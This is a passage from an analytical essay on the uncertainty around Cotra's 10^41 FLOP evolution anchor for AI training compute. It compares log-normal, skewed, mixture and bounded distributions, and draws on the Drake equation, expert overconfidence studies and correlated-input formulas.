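With 100,000 trials, the mean exponent is typically within about 0.004 of the exact answer, and the ends of the interval are within about 0.01. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so each additional correct digit requires 100 times as many. More trials make the arithmetic more precise but don't improve the inputs, so if the range for FLOP/s per animal is a guess, the interval for the total is too.

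The worked example does not need simulation because the formula is exact for independent log-normal inputs. Simulation is useful when the total is a sum of several uncertain products, since a sum of log-normal quantities is not log-normal. *Mass Inventory of the Solar System Beyond the Sun* uses 100,000 trials for this reason. It adds the fairly well-known masses of the planets to very uncertain ones, such as that of the Oort cloud, the distant shell of icy bodies around the Sun. Simulation can also handle inputs that depend on each other in complicated ways.

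When measurements exist, the random draws can come directly from them. This is called bootstrapping, and it avoids assuming a bell curve. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* uses it to turn differences between sampling sites into a distribution for the density of insects and their relatives in each type of habitat.

Simulation is also useful when an input has more than one peak. FLOP/s per animal could easily have several, because it depends on which model of the neuron is detailed enough. Suppose a coarse model and a detailed model are equally likely to be right, and that an average animal needs 10^2 FLOP/s under the coarse one and 10^6 under the detailed one. With the same time span and population as before, the median of the total is still about 2 × 10^41 FLOP, and the log variances still add. But multiplying the standard deviation by the usual 3.29 gives a 90% interval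 6.9 orders of magnitude wide, when the correct width is 5.6 (own calculation).

With two peaks, the median is also a poor guide to the true value. The total has only a 5% chance of being within a factor of ten of the median, because most of the probability is close to either 2 × 10^39 or 2 × 10^43 FLOP. In the log-normal example, the chance is 54%.

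## How did the estimate of 10^41 FLOP become a probability distribution?

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is the median of a probability distribution for the computation needed to train a transformative model. Much of the distribution's spread comes from uncertainty about what AI developers would need rather than uncertainty about animals.

### Where the inputs come from

Cotra took the age of nervous systems from timetree.org, a website that estimates when different groups of organisms diverged. She took the population from a blog post about how many wild animals of each kind are alive.

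Her estimate of 10^4 FLOP/s for a nematode is about 1.3 FLOP/s for each of the worm's 7,500 synapses. Her estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain is 1 to 10 FLOP/s for each of its 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (own calculation). Applying the human rate per synapse to the worm would therefore give about the same estimate as hers.

In Cotra's report, 10^21 nematodes together perform 10^25 FLOP/s, but she later puts the rate for all our ancestors combined at only 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s. Over a full billion years, that lower rate also gives about 10^41 FLOP (own calculation), so she may have worked backwards from the total.

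### Two steps from a number to a distribution

Cotra first put uncertainty on the time span, the population, the nematode's FLOP/s, and the efficiency of machine-learning architectures (the designs of neural networks) compared with brains. She then multiplied the result by another uncertain factor, with a median of 0 orders of magnitude (no change) and a standard deviation of about 5 orders.

| Factor | Central value | Spread stated in Part 3 of the report | What it describes |
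|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10^16 seconds | None | Evolution |
| Average population | 10^21 | None (10^20 to 10^22 for nematodes today) | Evolution |
| FLOP/s per nematode | 10^4 | None | Evolution |
| Architectures compared with brains | 10 times more computation, in Part 1 | About 3 orders either side | Developers |
| Further adjustment | No change | Standard deviation of about 5 orders, left skew | Developers |

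In Part 3, Cotra describes the distribution but doesn't say how wide she made the ranges for time, average population and FLOP/s per nematode. The calculation is in a separate Python notebook, *Biological anchor hypotheses for 2020 training computation requirements*. The worked example above uses stand-in ranges, which may be wider or narrower than hers.

She gives the spread for architectures only in passing, while discussing another hypothesis. There she assumes about 3 orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side, to match her earlier assumption about the size of a transformative model compared with the brain. She doesn't say whether those 3 orders mark a 90% interval, one standard deviation or something else.

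It is also unclear whether she used the centre of that distribution. In Part 1, she concluded that a transformative model would need about ten times as much computation as a brain to process the same amount of experience. Applying this factor would raise the median from 10^41 to 10^42 FLOP, but she still gives a median of about 10^41. She may have used the distribution's spread without the tenfold shift.

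The architecture factor and the further adjustment turn evolution's computation into an estimate of the computation a developer would need. Ahuja and Schmidt note that critics of the anchor don't explicitly distinguish between these two quantities, although the difference affects how to model the computation. Even if biologists proved that evolution performed exactly 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's distribution would still have a log standard deviation of at least 5.

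Reading the spread of her distribution as uncertainty about evolution therefore overstates that uncertainty. A standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude corresponds to a 90% interval about 16 orders wide, whereas the interval for evolution's computation in the worked example was 4.5 orders wide.

### What the left skew means

The further adjustment follows what Cotra calls a skew-log-normal distribution. It is like a log-normal distribution, except that the bell curve for the logarithm has a longer tail on one side.

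One way to produce such a curve is to draw two numbers, each from its own bell curve centred on zero, drop any minus sign from the second, and subtract it from the first. The subtraction can only lower the result, so the left tail becomes longer than the right. The wider the second curve is compared with the first, the stronger the skew.

Cotra says that the skew is to the left but not how strong it is. Her distribution lies somewhere between the two limits in the table (own calculation), which assume that evolution performed exactly 10^41 FLOP and that the adjustment has a median of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude.

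| Computation a developer would need | No skew | Strongest possible left skew |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance that it is below | 10^32.8 FLOP | 10^30.3 FLOP |
| Median | 10^41 FLOP | 10^41 FLOP |
| 5% chance that it is above | 10^49.2 FLOP | 10^46.1 FLOP |
| Chance of needing 10 orders less than evolution | 2% | 6% |
| Chance of needing 10 orders more than evolution | 2% | 0% |

With the median at zero, a developer is equally likely to need more or less computation than evolution did. The skew reflects the belief that developers could need far less than 10^41 FLOP but are unlikely to need vastly more. In Cotra's words, the probability keeps "decaying slowly at smaller and smaller levels of computation".

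Half of the distribution lies above 10^41, so it is a strange number to use as an upper bound. Cotra still thinks that evolution's computation would very likely be enough, because the even odds apply only if evolution is the right comparison, and she thinks one of her less demanding hypotheses is more likely to be right.

The spread of 5 orders of magnitude has little to do with biology either. Cotra first uses it for the lifetime anchor, the hypothesis that training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs from birth to age 32. She says there that she based it on her beliefs about algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that reduce the computation needed for a task. She skewed the lifetime distribution to the right because she expects developers to need more computation than a child's brain, and she reversed the skew for evolution.

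### Why the median stayed at 10^41

Cotra thought there were fairly straightforward ways for developers to improve on evolution. Animal populations are as large as their habitats can support, which is probably far larger than a search for intelligence needs. Developers could also design tests that measure the desired behaviour more cleanly than survival in the wild does. Cotra had moved the median for the lifetime anchor three orders of magnitude above the brain's computation, and she accepted that one could similarly argue for moving the evolution anchor down.

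She left the median unchanged partly to keep the report simple, and partly because she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other. She also suspected that 10^41 was too low for evolution, because it leaves out DNA and the forerunners of neurons. She describes not shifting the median as "an easy fudge" to make up for this.

The fudge mixes up the computation evolution did with the computation a developer would need. If 10^41 FLOP is too low for evolution, the estimate for evolution should go up, and a separate discount should bring the developer's requirement back down. The two corrections might cancel and leave 10^41 as the median for developers, but 10^41 would then no longer be the best guess at what evolution did.

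Another reason is that moving the evolution anchor down by more than three orders of magnitude would put it below the long-horizon neural network hypothesis, which has a median of 10^38 FLOP. That hypothesis assumes that developers train a network somewhat larger than a human brain on tasks where feedback takes months or years. They use stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of improving a network through many small adjustments. Putting the evolution anchor below this hypothesis seemed odd to Cotra, because the anchor is supposed to represent the view that training will be less efficient than gradient descent.

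Finally, she expected some machine-learning researchers to argue that a transformative model would need much more computation than evolution performed. She disagreed, but thought the distribution should give their view substantial weight.

Of these reasons, only the suspected undercount concerns how much computation animals did. The rest are about keeping the set of hypotheses sensible, which is reasonable in a forecast of AI but doesn't support 10^41 as an estimate of evolution's computation. Cotra says she hasn't investigated the inputs to the estimate "very thoroughly" and expects that more research could easily improve them.

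### The cut at the low end

Cotra next removed amounts of computation so small that developers would already have succeeded with them. She used AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft, as her benchmark. Training it took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much computation were enough for a transformative model, she argues, some company would probably have trained one already, or at least a model with a massive economic impact.

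She set the probability of anything below 10^23 FLOP to about zero and left the probability of anything above 10^27 FLOP unchanged. Between the two, the fraction she kept rises in a straight line on the logarithmic scale, so 10^25 FLOP keeps half its original probability. She then scaled each distribution back up so that its probabilities added to 100%.

The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon hypothesis's. The evolution anchor lost less than 5%, which makes sense because its median is 14 orders of magnitude above 10^27. Even with the strongest possible left skew, the further adjustment would put only about 2% of the anchor's probability below 10^27 (own calculation).

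Training runs have grown since then. Google's PaLM model took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, according to Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 blog post about Cotra's forecast, cites data in which the computation available for training grows 3.6-fold a year. Growth at that rate from PaLM's total until October 2026 would put the largest runs at about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. Starting instead from the 10^23 FLOP that the post gives for GPT-3 in 2020 would put them at about 3 × 10^26 (own calculation). These are extrapolations, and the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. Under either extrapolation, the largest runs are still more than 14 orders of magnitude short of 10^41.

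Repeating the cut today would require moving both ends up by three or four orders of magnitude and being confident that no existing model is transformative. The evolution anchor would still lose only a few per cent of its probability.

### The 10% weight

For the overall forecast, Cotra combined the six hypotheses with a seventh possibility, that none of them allows for enough computation. The three neural-network hypotheses differ in their horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has improved it.

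| Hypothesis | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10^28 after the cut | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (typically half a minute) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome anchor (as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes) | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (typically 9 hours) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (typically a year) | 10^38 | 15% |
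| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | None | 10% |

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10%, which is the difference between two of her other estimates. She thought there was a 90% chance that the evolution anchor or a less demanding hypothesis would work, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon hypothesis or a less demanding one would.

One of her arguments for the 90% is that machine learning has already matched some products of evolution with far less computation. Training AlphaStar took less computation than she estimates our ancestors performed in one second. If developers needed as much computation as evolution, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which biologists believe were tiny and resembled jellyfish.

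The weights imply at least a 15% chance that a developer using the methods of 2020 would need more than 10^41 FLOP (own calculation). Half of the evolution anchor's 10% weight lies above its median, which contributes 5%, and the last row of the table contributes 10%. The upper tail of the long-horizon hypothesis would raise the total a little.

### How 10^41 lost its spread

Most later accounts give the median but not the distribution around it. Epoch AI's summary gives "a median of ~1e41 FLOP" and the 10% weight. It lists several reasons for uncertainty, including how to count evolution's computation at all, but gives no range.

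An AI safety textbook then took the figure from that summary. CeSIA's *Forecasting* repeats the median, the weight and the comparison with PaLM, and mentions "considerable uncertainty" in the calculation without quantifying it. It also copies Epoch AI's weights of 15% for the short-horizon hypothesis and 20% for the long-horizon one, which are the reverse of those in Cotra's report.

Ahuja and Schmidt list 10^41 as the "original estimate" and measure the effect of each criticism against it. They suggest that readers who accept their energy-based approach might lower the estimate to 1.79 × 10^40. They give this number to three significant figures, but the change would lower the median by about 0.7 orders of magnitude in a distribution with a standard deviation of at least 5 orders.

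A change in the inputs can go unnoticed if their product stays the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of Cotra's report, uses 10^20 animals at 10^5 FLOP/s each, a tenth of Cotra's population and ten times her rate, and also reaches 10^41 FLOP. The review warns that the estimate is not exact and calls evolution's computation irrelevant except as an extreme upper bound.

Four years later, the same blog's retrospective puts the anchor at 10^45 FLOP, again without a range, and doesn't explain the change. Ahuja and Schmidt list 10^45 for an estimate based on Earth's energy budget, but the retrospective doesn't mention that estimate, and the number may be a mistake. It is less than one standard deviation from Cotra's median for what a developer would need, but above the worked example's 90% interval for the computation evolution did, which ends at 10^43.6.

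The retrospective's argument hardly depends on which number is right. Astral Codex Ten finds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and that keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis would barely change the forecast. Cotra's largest error was about algorithmic progress. She expected training efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it tripled each year according to the data cited in the post.

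The post also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the rate at which computation gets cheaper. Cotra had given a wide distribution to the computation required under each hypothesis, but not to these rates. The model gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by the time the post says forecasters now typically expect it. Astral Codex Ten suggests that using distributions for the rates might have led to a formal analysis of which inputs mattered most and more uncertainty about early dates.

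## When is a single number enough, and when is a log-normal distribution the right choice?

Most people who cite Cotra's estimate quote only the 10^41 FLOP, which is enough for some purposes. Anyone can check it by adding three exponents and see how a different population or rate would change it, without running software or trusting someone's choice of distribution.

A distribution is harder to check than a single number. Lumina, which makes the modelling software Analytica, rebuilt the model of alien civilisations in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* and got a median of 1.8, where the paper gives 0.32. The paper has two versions of its most uncertain input, and Lumina couldn't tell which version produced which result, even after reading the original code. A reader who has only Cotra's report would also struggle to check her distribution, because the widths of three of its inputs are in a separate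 notebook.

A single number doesn't show how far off it might be. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that anyone who calculates with point estimates implicitly claims complete certainty about every input. How much the missing uncertainty matters depends on the question.

### When the spread decides the answer

Suppose a developer can run 10^36 FLOP and wants to know the chance this is enough, assuming the evolution anchor is the right comparison. The worked example's median of about 2 × 10^41 FLOP is 5.35 orders of magnitude higher, so treating it as a point estimate gives a chance of zero.

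If the developer needs exactly as much computation as evolution performed, the log standard deviation is 1.36, as in the worked example. The budget is then 3.9 standard deviations below the median, so the chance that it is enough is about 0.004%. Cotra also allowed for developers needing more or less computation than evolution, with a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude. Combining the two standard deviations by the square-root rule gives about 5.2, which raises the chance to 15%. The table repeats the calculation for other budgets, using a symmetrical bell curve throughout (own calculation).

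| Budget (FLOP) | Point estimate | Log standard deviation 1.36 | Log standard deviation 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 0% | practically 0% | 0.3% |
| 10^36 | 0% | 0.004% | 15% |
| 10^40 | 0% | 16% | 40% |
| 10^43 | 100% | 89% | 62% |

The extrapolations above put today's largest training runs at a little under 10^27 FLOP. For a budget of 10^27 FLOP, the single number gives nearly the right answer whichever spread we use. At 10^36 FLOP, the developer's choice between ignoring the possibility and planning for it depends on the spread.

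A rough test is to divide the distance between the estimate and the threshold, in orders of magnitude, by the log standard deviation. If the result is more than 3, the chance that the true value is on the other side of the threshold is below about 1 in 700, and most people don't need the distribution. But the test requires a rough idea of the spread, so whoever publishes a single number should say whether it could be off by a factor of ten or a factor of a million.

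### How distributions changed the Drake equation

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord apply this reasoning to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. People who find it puzzling usually multiply best guesses in the Drake equation and get a large number of civilisations.

A toy example in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* shows how multiplying single numbers can mislead. The chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10^-44. Drawing each factor at random from that range instead gives an empty galaxy 21% of the time.

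Both calculations give an average of 100 civilisations. With random factors, the median is only about 9 (own calculation), because a few draws with very many civilisations raise the average. A few small factors in the same draw are enough to leave the galaxy empty.

Published estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy run from 3 × 10^-4 to 10^8, and 64% of them are above 100. In their first analysis of the Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues drew a value for each factor at random from those published for it, multiplied the values together and repeated this many times. In 30% of the results the expected number was below one, which they treat as the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy.

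They then chose distributions of their own. Six of the seven factors are log-uniform, so every order of magnitude within a range is equally likely. They calculated the seventh, the fraction of habitable planets on which life starts, from the rate at which life arises, and gave that rate a log-normal distribution with a median of one start per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The chance of being alone in the galaxy becomes 52%, and the chance of being alone in the observable universe 38%.

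Distributions can also be updated on evidence. If no civilisation has ever settled our part of the galaxy, the 52% rises to 99.6% in the model. The median for the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of about 10^37, while the median lifetime of a civilisation hardly changes. The most uncertain input changes most, which nobody could work out from seven single numbers. But Lumina could not reproduce the result for settlement, so its exact size deserves some caution.

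### Replies to the result

*SSC Journal Club* (2018), a blog review published within a month of the paper, recommended it as important. Lumina agreed with the conclusion but called the range for the origin of life implausibly large. In Lumina's reconstruction, the middle half of the distribution runs from 2 × 10^-15 to 4 × 10^14 starts per planet.

The paper's result depends heavily on that range. Sandberg and colleagues report that even if every other factor takes its most optimistic published value, uncertainty about the origin of life leaves a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. When Lumina replaced the range with less extreme assumptions, the chance fell to between 17% and 23%. Even that chance is far too high for an empty galaxy to be a paradox, but it is less than half of 52%.

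Lumina also ran both versions of the input with medians in place of distributions. One version gave a 0% chance of being alone and the other 100%, compared with 48% and 84% when distributions were used. I find this the most persuasive argument for distributions, because two defensible readings of the same paper give opposite answers with point estimates but only moderately different ones with distributions.

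A more general objection to widening the ranges in the Drake equation is that several of its factors are fractions, which can be arbitrarily small but can't exceed 1, so wider ranges mostly add low values. The three factors in evolution's computation have no such upper limit, so widening their ranges spreads the total in both directions without moving the median.

The physicist Brandon Carter argued that people will always find themselves on a planet where life began, however rare such planets are, so we can't infer from life on Earth alone how easily life starts. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) builds on a rebuttal of this argument to derive a statistical lower limit for the equation. Such a limit could cut off part of the low tail that Sandberg and colleagues rely on.

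Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, write that scientists and the public still largely see the paradox as unresolved. They think the number of civilisations in the whole galaxy is the wrong quantity, since most would be too far away to detect. They instead use a simulation to estimate the chance that a signal would have reached Earth in the 65 years that people have been able to receive one. Across a wide range of assumptions the median chance is below 42%, and it is below 6% if life elsewhere takes about as long to develop as it did here. They too find the silence unsurprising, but without relying on a spread of 50 orders of magnitude for the origin of life.

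### Why the mean misleads

Someone who wants to summarise a distribution with one number has to choose between the mean and the median. In Sandberg and colleagues' model, the mean number of civilisations in our galaxy is 27 million and the median is 0.32. Quoting the mean would suggest a crowded galaxy, though the model gives a 52% chance that we are alone in it.

For a log-normal distribution, the gap depends only on the log standard deviation:

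log10(mean ÷ median) = 1.15 × (log standard deviation)²

This follows from the usual formula, mean = median × e^(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. A natural logarithm is 2.303 times the base-10 one, so s is 2.303 times the log standard deviation. Substituting this into the formula and converting the result back to base 10 leaves a factor of 2.303 ÷ 2, or 1.15.

Because the formula squares the spread, the gap between the mean and the median grows very quickly. At 0.61, the log standard deviation for the nematodes, the mean is 2.7 times the median. At 1.36, as in the worked example, it is about 140 times the median, and at 5 it is about 10^29 times (own calculation, as is the rest of this comparison). The worked example has a mean of about 3 × 10^43 FLOP, close to the top of its 90% interval, and there is a 94% chance that the true total is lower. With a median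 of 10^41 and a log standard deviation of 5, the mean is about 6 × 10^69 FLOP, and the chance that the true value is at least that high is about 1 in 230 million.

Simulation doesn't solve the problem. With a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude, the average of 100,000 simulated totals would typically be more than ten orders of magnitude below the true mean, because the huge values that determine the mean are too rare to appear in the sample.

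A company that pays for every operation and runs many similar projects needs the mean to work out its average cost. But evolution's total is one unknown number, and the mean describes it poorly because the true value is almost certainly lower. It is better to state the median and an interval, such as 2 × 10^41 FLOP with a 90% interval of 1.3 × 10^39 to 3.9 × 10^43.

### Is there a good reason for the log-normal?

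The usual argument for a log-normal total comes from the central limit theorem. The sum of many independent random terms roughly follows a bell curve, almost whatever the distributions of the terms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so a product of many independent factors is roughly log-normal.

In the 2008 conference paper *The Statistical Drake Equation*, Maccone applies this argument to the number of civilisations in the galaxy. He replaces each of the seven numbers in the equation with a random variable and concludes that their product is log-normal. In a later paper, *SETI and Darwinian Evolution Merged Mathematically*, he states that this result requires the number of terms to increase indefinitely.

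The example in the Defense Intelligence Agency's *An Introduction to the Statistical Drake Equation* (2010), which reprints the 2008 paper, suggests that seven factors are not close to infinitely many, although the document calls the two "almost the same thing". Multiplying the seven best guesses gives 3,500 civilisations, while the log-normal has a median of 1,740 and a mean of 4,590. The document treats the mean as the important value and concludes that the statistical version improves the prospects of finding another civilisation.

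That improvement comes from the approximation. For independent factors, the mean of the product is exactly the product of the means. The example uses the seven best guesses as the means, so the true mean is still 3,500, and the log-normal overstates it by 31% (own calculation).

*Astrobiology*, a study that uses Maccone's method, splits the equation into 49 factors because the log-normal becomes more reliable as the number of factors grows. Adding factors helps only if no single factor dominates the uncertainty. Sandberg and colleagues found that the product of their seven factors had a distribution shaped roughly like two overlapping bell curves, because the fraction of planets with life was so uncertain, with most of its probability near 0 or 1.

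The theorem applies less well to the estimate of evolution's computation, which has only three factors, one of them dominant. Splitting FLOP/s per animal into neurons, synapses per neuron and FLOP/s per synapse would make five factors, but the uncertainty about how much detail matters would still be in just one of them.

A log-normal is also a reasonable default when someone is willing to state only a middle value and a log standard deviation. The Defense Intelligence Agency document cites a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that among all distributions with a given standard deviation, the bell curve has the most entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Choosing a bell curve for the logarithm therefore assumes the least beyond those two numbers. The choice also lets anyone use the square-root rule, but it isn't evidence that the quantities being estimated for animals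 actually follow a log-normal.

The result also depends on the choice of scale. Shannon proved that a flat distribution has the most entropy when only the two limits are given, but the distribution can be flat on an ordinary scale or a logarithmic one. *Beyond Mediocrity* (2023) compares three choices for the probability that life arises on a habitable planet: flat in the probability, flat in its logarithm and flat in its reciprocal. These choices give medians of 500,000, 10,000 and 200 FLOP/s when applied to a range of 10^2 to 10^6 FLOP/s per animal (own calculation). A flat distribution on the logarithmic scale is the natural choice for someone who can't say which order of magnitude is right.

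### Other shapes

A log-uniform distribution suits an input when we can set believable limits but have no reason to favour any value between them. A skewed distribution suits someone who thinks large errors are more likely in one direction, as Cotra did for the computation that developers need. A mixture, which is a weighted combination of several distributions, suits an input that depends on which of several theories is right, such as how finely a computer must simulate a neuron.

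The table compares four distributions for the computation a developer would need. All four have a median of about 2 × 10^41 FLOP and a log standard deviation of 5.2, and the mixture consists of two equally likely bell curves whose centres are 10 orders of magnitude apart (own calculation).

| Shape on the logarithmic scale | Mean (FLOP) | 90% interval (FLOP) | Chance below 10^36 | Chance below 10^30 | Chance within tenfold of the median |
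|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve (log-normal) | 10^72.5 | 10^32.8 to 10^49.9 | 15% | 1.5% | 15% |
| Flat (log-uniform) | 10^48.7 | 10^33.2 to 10^49.5 | 20% | 0% | 11% |
| Strongest possible left skew | 10^45.8 | 10^30.3 to 10^46.6 | 20% | 5% | 15% |
| Two peaks (mixture) | 10^48.2 | 10^34.6 to 10^48.1 | 20% | practically 0% | 0.2% |

For a budget of 10^36 FLOP, the shape of the distribution matters much less than its spread. Changing the shape raises the chance from 15% to 20%, whereas changing the log standard deviation from 1.36 to 5.2 raises it from 0.004% to 15%. The shape matters more at 10^30 FLOP, where the chance ranges from zero to 5% depending on the shape, so small probabilities from the tail of a log-normal are not very reliable. The distributions have the same median, but their means differ by more than 26 orders of magnitude, which is another reason not to quote the means.

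Some researchers use more extreme shapes. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) considers a U-shaped distribution for an unknown fraction, with most of the probability close to 0 or 1. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) proposes a distribution for someone who doesn't know how many orders of magnitude to allow. It treats a range of 10 to 100 orders of magnitude much as a log-uniform distribution treats a range of 10 to 100. We hardly need this distribution for evolution's computation, because estimates of animal numbers and neural activity at least limit the plausible range to tens of orders of magnitude.

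### When no shape can be defended

Someone who knows the limits of an input but can't justify a distribution shape can still calculate bounds on the probabilities. Iskandar (2026) warns in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* that a single probability model built on weak evidence can give a misleading impression of precision. A probability box instead uses two curves, which give the lowest and highest possible chance that the quantity is below any given value. More information brings the curves closer together, and they merge when the distribution is fully known.

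To combine several inputs, Iskandar divides each one's probability scale into slices and finds the range of values each slice could contain. Every combination of slices gives a lowest and a highest possible result. Adding up the probabilities of the combinations gives the bounds for the total.

Splitting each input's range in two at its median is enough to show how this works for evolution's computation. If we treat the three ranges in the worked example as hard limits, keep their medians and assume that the inputs are independent, there are eight equally likely combinations of lower and upper halves. The total could be below 10^40 FLOP in the four combinations where FLOP/s per animal is in its lower half, but no combination guarantees it. The chance that the total is below 10^40 FLOP is therefore between 0% and 50%, compared with 16% for the log-normal (own calculation).

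If the limits really are hard, the total must lie between 1.6 × 10^38 and 3.2 × 10^44 FLOP. This end-to-end range is too wide for a 90% interval, but it is correct for someone who knows only the limits. Probability bounds avoid assuming information we don't have, but bounds of 0% and 50% won't help a developer much. They are most useful for checking whether the distribution's shape matters to a decision. If the decision would be the same anywhere within the bounds, the shape doesn't matter. Otherwise, someone has to justify a particular shape.

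### Stated intervals are usually too narrow

All of these methods use the stated ranges without correction, and people tend to state ranges that are too narrow. *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, by McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, reports that people's 90% intervals typically contain the true value only about half the time. The researchers asked IT professionals and university students about the technology industry and the students' university. Experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

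In *A study of expert overconfidence*, Lin and Bier (2008) analysed roughly 5,000 expert 90% intervals for quantities whose true values later became known. Overconfidence varied significantly between studies and between experts, so no single correction suits everyone.

Changing how experts are asked for a range can reduce overconfidence. *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts gave realistic lower and upper limits and a best guess, and only then rated how confident they were in the range. Their 80% intervals contained the truth 68% of the time, a clear improvement on earlier studies. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, found that combining several people's intervals also reduces overconfidence.

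*Wide of the Mark* reports that people made the opposite error for chance events with known probabilities, giving distributions that were too wide. The inputs to evolution's computation are unknown facts rather than chance events, so the studies of unknown quantities seem the better guide. We can't check this directly, because nobody knows the true FLOP/s of an average animal.

If a 90% interval is correctly centred but has only a 50% chance of containing the truth, the true log standard deviation is 2.4 times the stated one. The table shows the worked example with this correction and with the smaller factor of 1.3 implied by the 68% hit rate (own calculation).

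| Correction | Width of 90% interval for the total (orders of magnitude) | Chance that the total is below 10^36 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 0.004% |
| All inputs 1.3 times wider | 5.8 | 0.1% |
| All inputs 2.4 times wider | 10.9 | 5% |

Widening every input by the same factor widens the total by that factor and leaves the median at about 2 × 10^41 FLOP. With the larger correction, the 90% interval runs from about 10^36 to 10^47, and the chance that the total is below 10^36 is more than a thousand times higher than before. Most of the widening comes from FLOP/s per animal. Widening that input alone by a factor of 2.4 gives an interval 10.0 orders of magnitude wide, while widening only the population gives 6.3.

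## What changes when the inputs are linked, or when the total is a sum over many kinds of animal?

The worked example treats the population and the FLOP/s per animal as independent, and every animal as a copy of one average animal. If the errors in the two inputs are linked, the interval for the total can be much narrower or wider than 4.5 orders of magnitude, but the median stays the same. Adding up separate groups of animals can change the median as well as the interval.

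### The correlation term

When the errors in two inputs are linked, the 2ab term in the square-root rule no longer averages zero. It depends on their correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two errors move together. At a positive correlation, a population that is higher than expected tends to go with a higher rate per animal. At a negative correlation, it tends to go with a lower one. For log-normal inputs, the rule for the widths of 90% intervals gains one term:

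width of total = √(width₁² + width₂² + width₃² + 2 × correlation × width₂ × width₃)

Here width₂ is the width for the population and width₃ is the width for the FLOP/s per animal. The time span is still independent of both. With widths of 0.3, 2 and 4 orders of magnitude, the extra term is 16 times the correlation. I calculated both this figure and the table myself.

| Correlation | Width of 90% interval | 90% interval (FLOP) | Chance that the total is below 10^40 FLOP |
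|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 10^40.3 to 10^42.4 | 1% |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 10^39.6 to 10^43.1 | 10% |
| 0 | 4.5 | 10^39.1 to 10^43.6 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 10^38.7 to 10^44.0 | 20% |
| 1 | 6.0 | 10^38.4 to 10^44.4 | 23% |

The median is about 2 × 10^41 FLOP in every row. At a correlation of 1, the interval is almost as wide as the end-to-end range of 6.3 orders of magnitude, because the population and the rate then reach their upper ends together.

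The correlation in the formula is between the exponents, and it can be very different from the correlation between the quantities. *Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals* (Rook and Kerman, 2015) gives the formula for converting one into the other. With the widths used here, a correlation of −0.5 between the exponents corresponds to −0.007 between the number of animals and the FLOP/s per animal (own calculation). Someone who simulated both inputs and checked their correlation on the ordinary scale would probably conclude that they were unrelated.

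### Where a link could come from

The inputs are most likely to be linked through the choice of the average animal. Cotra chose a nematode, which gives a population of 10^21 and a rate of 10^4 FLOP/s. If she had chosen today's humans instead, the population would have been 7 × 10^9 and the rate 10^15 FLOP/s. The population would have been about 11 orders of magnitude lower and the rate 11 higher, so their product would hardly have changed. Astral Codex Ten's review made a much smaller swap of the same kind.

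A forecaster who is unsure which animal to choose therefore makes negatively correlated errors in the population and the rate. Suppose that all the uncertainty about the population comes from this choice, and that an animal ten times rarer always does ten times as much computation. The correlation is then exactly −0.5 (own calculation), and learning the true population would not narrow the interval for the total. If the population turned out to be ten times as large as expected, the best guess for the rate would fall tenfold, leaving the estimated total unchanged.

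The correlation in the formula is between errors in someone's estimates, which is different from the ecological pattern that small species are more abundant than large ones. For a forecaster who has settled on nematodes, the errors have separate causes. A biologist might miscount worms because the soil samples came from unusual places, which has nothing to do with how much computation a synapse needs. The correlation between the errors is then close to zero, however strongly abundance and brain size are related across species.

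Defining the population as all animals with neurons doesn't completely remove the link between population size and the average rate per animal. Suppose 10^21 nematodes perform 10^25 FLOP/s in total and a small number of larger animals perform another 10^25. The average is 2 × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal. If there are instead 10^22 nematodes, each with the same rate as before, the average falls to 1.1 × 10^4, because the larger animals are a smaller share of the population (own calculation).

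The correlation could also be positive. Someone who adds the forerunners of neurons and the simulation of DNA, both missing from Cotra's estimate, would count more organisms and also assign more computation to each. But a correlation close to 1 or −1 is hard to believe. At −1, every tenfold increase in the population would have to come with a hundredfold decrease in the rate, because the interval for the rate is twice as wide.

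### Adding up groups of animals

The average animal can be avoided by estimating each group separately:

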